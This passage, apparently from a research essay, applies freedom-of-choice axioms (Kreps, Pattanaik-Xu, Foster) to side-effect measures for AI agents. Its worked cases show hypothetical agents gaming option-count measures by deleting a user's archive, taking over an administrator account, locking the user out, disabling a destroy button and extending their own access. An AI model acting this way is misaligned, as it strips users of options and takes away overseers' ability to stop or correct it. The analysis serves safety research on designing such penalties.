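Satisfying the axioms doesn't make an agent safe. Of the four measures that use the agent's menu, three satisfy both axioms, and all three lead the agent to lock the user out. Only the fourth, which satisfies neither axiom, can prevent this.

### Whose options and which tastes

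Monotonicity is plausible when the person who ranks the menus will also choose from them. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows how it fails otherwise. If nature picks an item at random, adding a below-average item makes the menu worse. If a mortal enemy picks, a menu is only as good as its worst item, so adding an item can make the menu worse but never better.

A user who thinks about her agent's menu is in a similar position, because the agent will do the choosing. Suppose she wants report A and fears that the agent will pick at random. Her chance of getting A is 1/2 if the agent's menu is {A, B} and 1/3 if it is {A, B, C}. She therefore has a reason to withhold the administrator password, which would add options to the agent's menu. Kreps's axioms apply to whichever menu the designer chooses, and they don't require the designer to choose the user's.

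The axioms also don't specify the tastes. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique represent every preference that satisfies the axioms as a group of simpler choosers who each know exactly what they want, and they measure the preference's complexity by the number of choosers needed. A ranking of the full-disk menus that ignores C needs two, one who wants A most and one who wants B most. A ranking in which each of *n* options always adds value to a menu needs *n*. A designer who picks the taste states decides which of these choosers to include.

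Foster describes a ranking that doesn't require weighting the possible tastes. It puts one menu at least as high as another only if every possible taste agrees. On the user's menu, it ranks {A, B} above {B}, but it can't compare {A} with {B} or weigh the loss of A against 0.2 of task reward. As we admit more tastes, it ranks fewer pairs of menus, until it can rank one menu above another only when the first contains the second.

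Kenneth Arrow's version fills these gaps by giving each taste a probability. Foster notes that if all possible rankings of the options are equally likely, Arrow's version can reduce to counting the options. The scores of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for the agent's menus on the full disk are such counts divided by three.

### Telling options apart

Counting may look like a neutral choice for a designer who doesn't want to judge what people should value. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, gave three axioms that force it:

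- All menus with only one option offer equal freedom.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

The last axiom is also called independence, but it has nothing to do with lotteries.

The proof starts with the menus {train} and {car}, which rank equally because neither offers a choice. Adding a bus to both preserves the tie, so {train, bus} and {car, bus} also rank equally. By repeating such swaps, we can turn any menu into any other of the same size without changing its rank. A two-option menu ranks strictly above either of its options alone, and adding the same further options to both menus preserves this. A menu with more options therefore always ranks higher, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

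Pattanaik and Xu called this principle naive and took their result as a reason to reject an axiom. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) repeats their example. If {train} and {blue car} offer equal freedom, then so do {train, red car} and {blue car, red car}. The principle thus counts a trivial variant as much as a real alternative, even though {blue car, red car} hardly offers a choice of transport.

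They blamed the third axiom. Foster puts more of the responsibility on the first, because treating every single option alike leaves little to do except count. He weakens the second so that adding an option only has to leave a menu no worse, and the third so that adding an option to both menus can't reverse their ranking but can make them tie. The only rankings that remain either count options up to some ceiling, above which more options add nothing, or treat all menus as equal.

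In later work, Pattanaik and Xu grouped similar options and counted the groups. Van Hees objects that this ignores how much options differ, so that a blue train and a red bus offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine. Measuring the differences is hard. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, and the distance from a menu to a new option is the distance to the nearest option already on it. We still require all single-option menus to offer equal choice. If we add the same option to two menus that offer equal choice, the menu farther from that option must then offer more. If one menu already offers more choice, it must still do so after the addition, provided the new option is at least as far from it as from the other menu.

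The menus {1} and {4} rank equally. Adding 3 to each puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}, and then adding 2 keeps {1, 2, 3} ahead of {2, 3, 4}, since 2 is one week from the nearest option in both menus. But if we add 2 first, {2, 4} is ahead of {1, 2}, and then adding 3 keeps {2, 3, 4} ahead of {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first result. Using the farthest option instead of the nearest also leads to a contradiction.

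If the taste states are right, Kreps's formula assigns no extra value to trivial variants. For example, a second car that differs only in colour adds nothing for a user who never cares about colour. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, defends the related condition that an option adds no intrinsic value if any rational person would like it less than those already available. Counting options violates both conditions. But to apply Kreps's formula this way, the designer has to know which differences people care about, and she turned to counting to avoid that question.

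The proposals for AI agents mostly measure flexibility by counting options. Relative reachability weights all states equally by default, and POWER gives each state a separate random reward in its main examples. An agent could exploit such a count. Suppose it deletes the archive and installs two converters, so the user can save report B in three formats. If each format is a goal, her power rises to 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit if the agent had compressed the archive. The agent would rate this as better, even though she can no longer write report A.

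Krakovna and colleagues similarly criticize empowerment because it might stay the same if an agent swapped the sushi on the belt for a vase. A cap at the baseline prevents such swaps and would work equally well on the user's menu.

### The exchange rate with the task

Two measures can rank every menu identically and still lead an agent to act differently. Suppose a user can write any of four reports, and deleting a file would remove one of them but earn the agent an extra 0.2 of task reward. The user's loss is 1 if we count the reports, or 0.42 bits if we take the logarithm of the count. The agent keeps the file if the weight on the measure is above 0.2 for the count or above 0.48 for the logarithm. Kreps's axioms can't distinguish these measures. Heitzig and Potham's additional axioms select the logarithm but don't set its weight.

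A designer could set the weight for losing the archive by asking the user how much free space she would give up to keep it. The formula would then apply the same weight to losses she has never considered, which is safe only if its taste states resemble hers.

### Flexibility for people, commitment for the agent

The full disk suggests a mixed design that rewards the agent for the user's options and penalises it for gaining options of its own. Let the score be

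$$\text{task reward} + \kappa \times \text{user's power} - \mu \times \text{agent's gains},$$

where power is in bits, and the agent's gains are the average increase in its attainable value for A, B and C, compared with doing nothing.

Each term deters actions that the other does not. When κ is above 0.2, the term for the user's power deters the agent from deleting her account, or from locking her out and then restricting itself to hide its gains. The penalty on gains deters a takeover that leaves her power unchanged because the agent still writes whichever report she asks for. Under the mixed design, that takeover scores 1 + κ − μ/3 and compressing scores 0.8 + κ, so the agent declines the takeover when μ is above 0.6.

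Now suppose malicious software is encrypting the disk while the user sleeps. If the agent does nothing, the archive is lost, and the agent and the user each have only {B}. The agent can stop the software by taking the administrator account, without locking the user out. She then keeps {A, B}, which is worth 1 bit more, and the agent has {A, B, C}, a gain of 2/3. The agent acts only if κ is above 2μ/3. With κ = 0.3 and μ = 0.7, which are high enough for the original problem, it does nothing. If κ is raised to 0.5, it saves the archive.

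So some weights work for both cases, but a destroy button makes them much harder to find. Suppose the button gives the user 1 bit of power, there is a 50% chance that she will press it, and the agent believes its help is worth *d* bits to her. The agent then expects disabling the button to raise her power by *d*/2 − 1 bits. If the agent's average attainable value is 2/3 while it is running and 0 once destroyed, disabling the button raises its expected value by 1/3. It leaves the button alone only if μ/3 is more than κ(*d*/2 − 1), and it saves the archive only if μ is below 1.5κ. Both conditions can hold only if *d* is below 3. An agent that thinks its help is worth 3 bits or more will either disable the button or fail to save the archive, whatever weights the designer chooses.

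Changing the penalty doesn't easily fix this. Half of the penalty for the rescue comes from saving the archive, since the agent can then write report A too. The designer could penalise only options that the agent has and the user lacks, which would halve the penalty. But an agent that disables its destroy button can still write A and B, which the user can also write, so the new penalty would not discourage it from disabling the button.

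The two cases differ in what the user would authorise. She could set up an emergency account in advance that works for an hour, records everything the agent does and gives no access to the destroy button. If the designer includes those abilities in the baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for using them to save the archive, and the designer can set μ as high as the button case requires. A separate system should enforce the one-hour limit, because an agent with full control of the machine could extend its own access.

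The agent's own commitments are a poor substitute. Heitzig and Potham prove that, if people are rational and the robot maximises perfectly, the robot does at least as well if it commits to a plan as if it doesn't. But the plan in their proof is the one the robot would have chosen anyway. If that plan includes disabling the destroy button, committing to it makes the robot more predictable but no easier to stop.

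Advance permission also requires the user to think of the emergency beforehand, as the designer of the box-moving robot had to think of the vase. The consequences of forgetting are different, though. If she leaves an emergency off the list, the agent may fail to save an archive, but it gains no reason to take over the machine.
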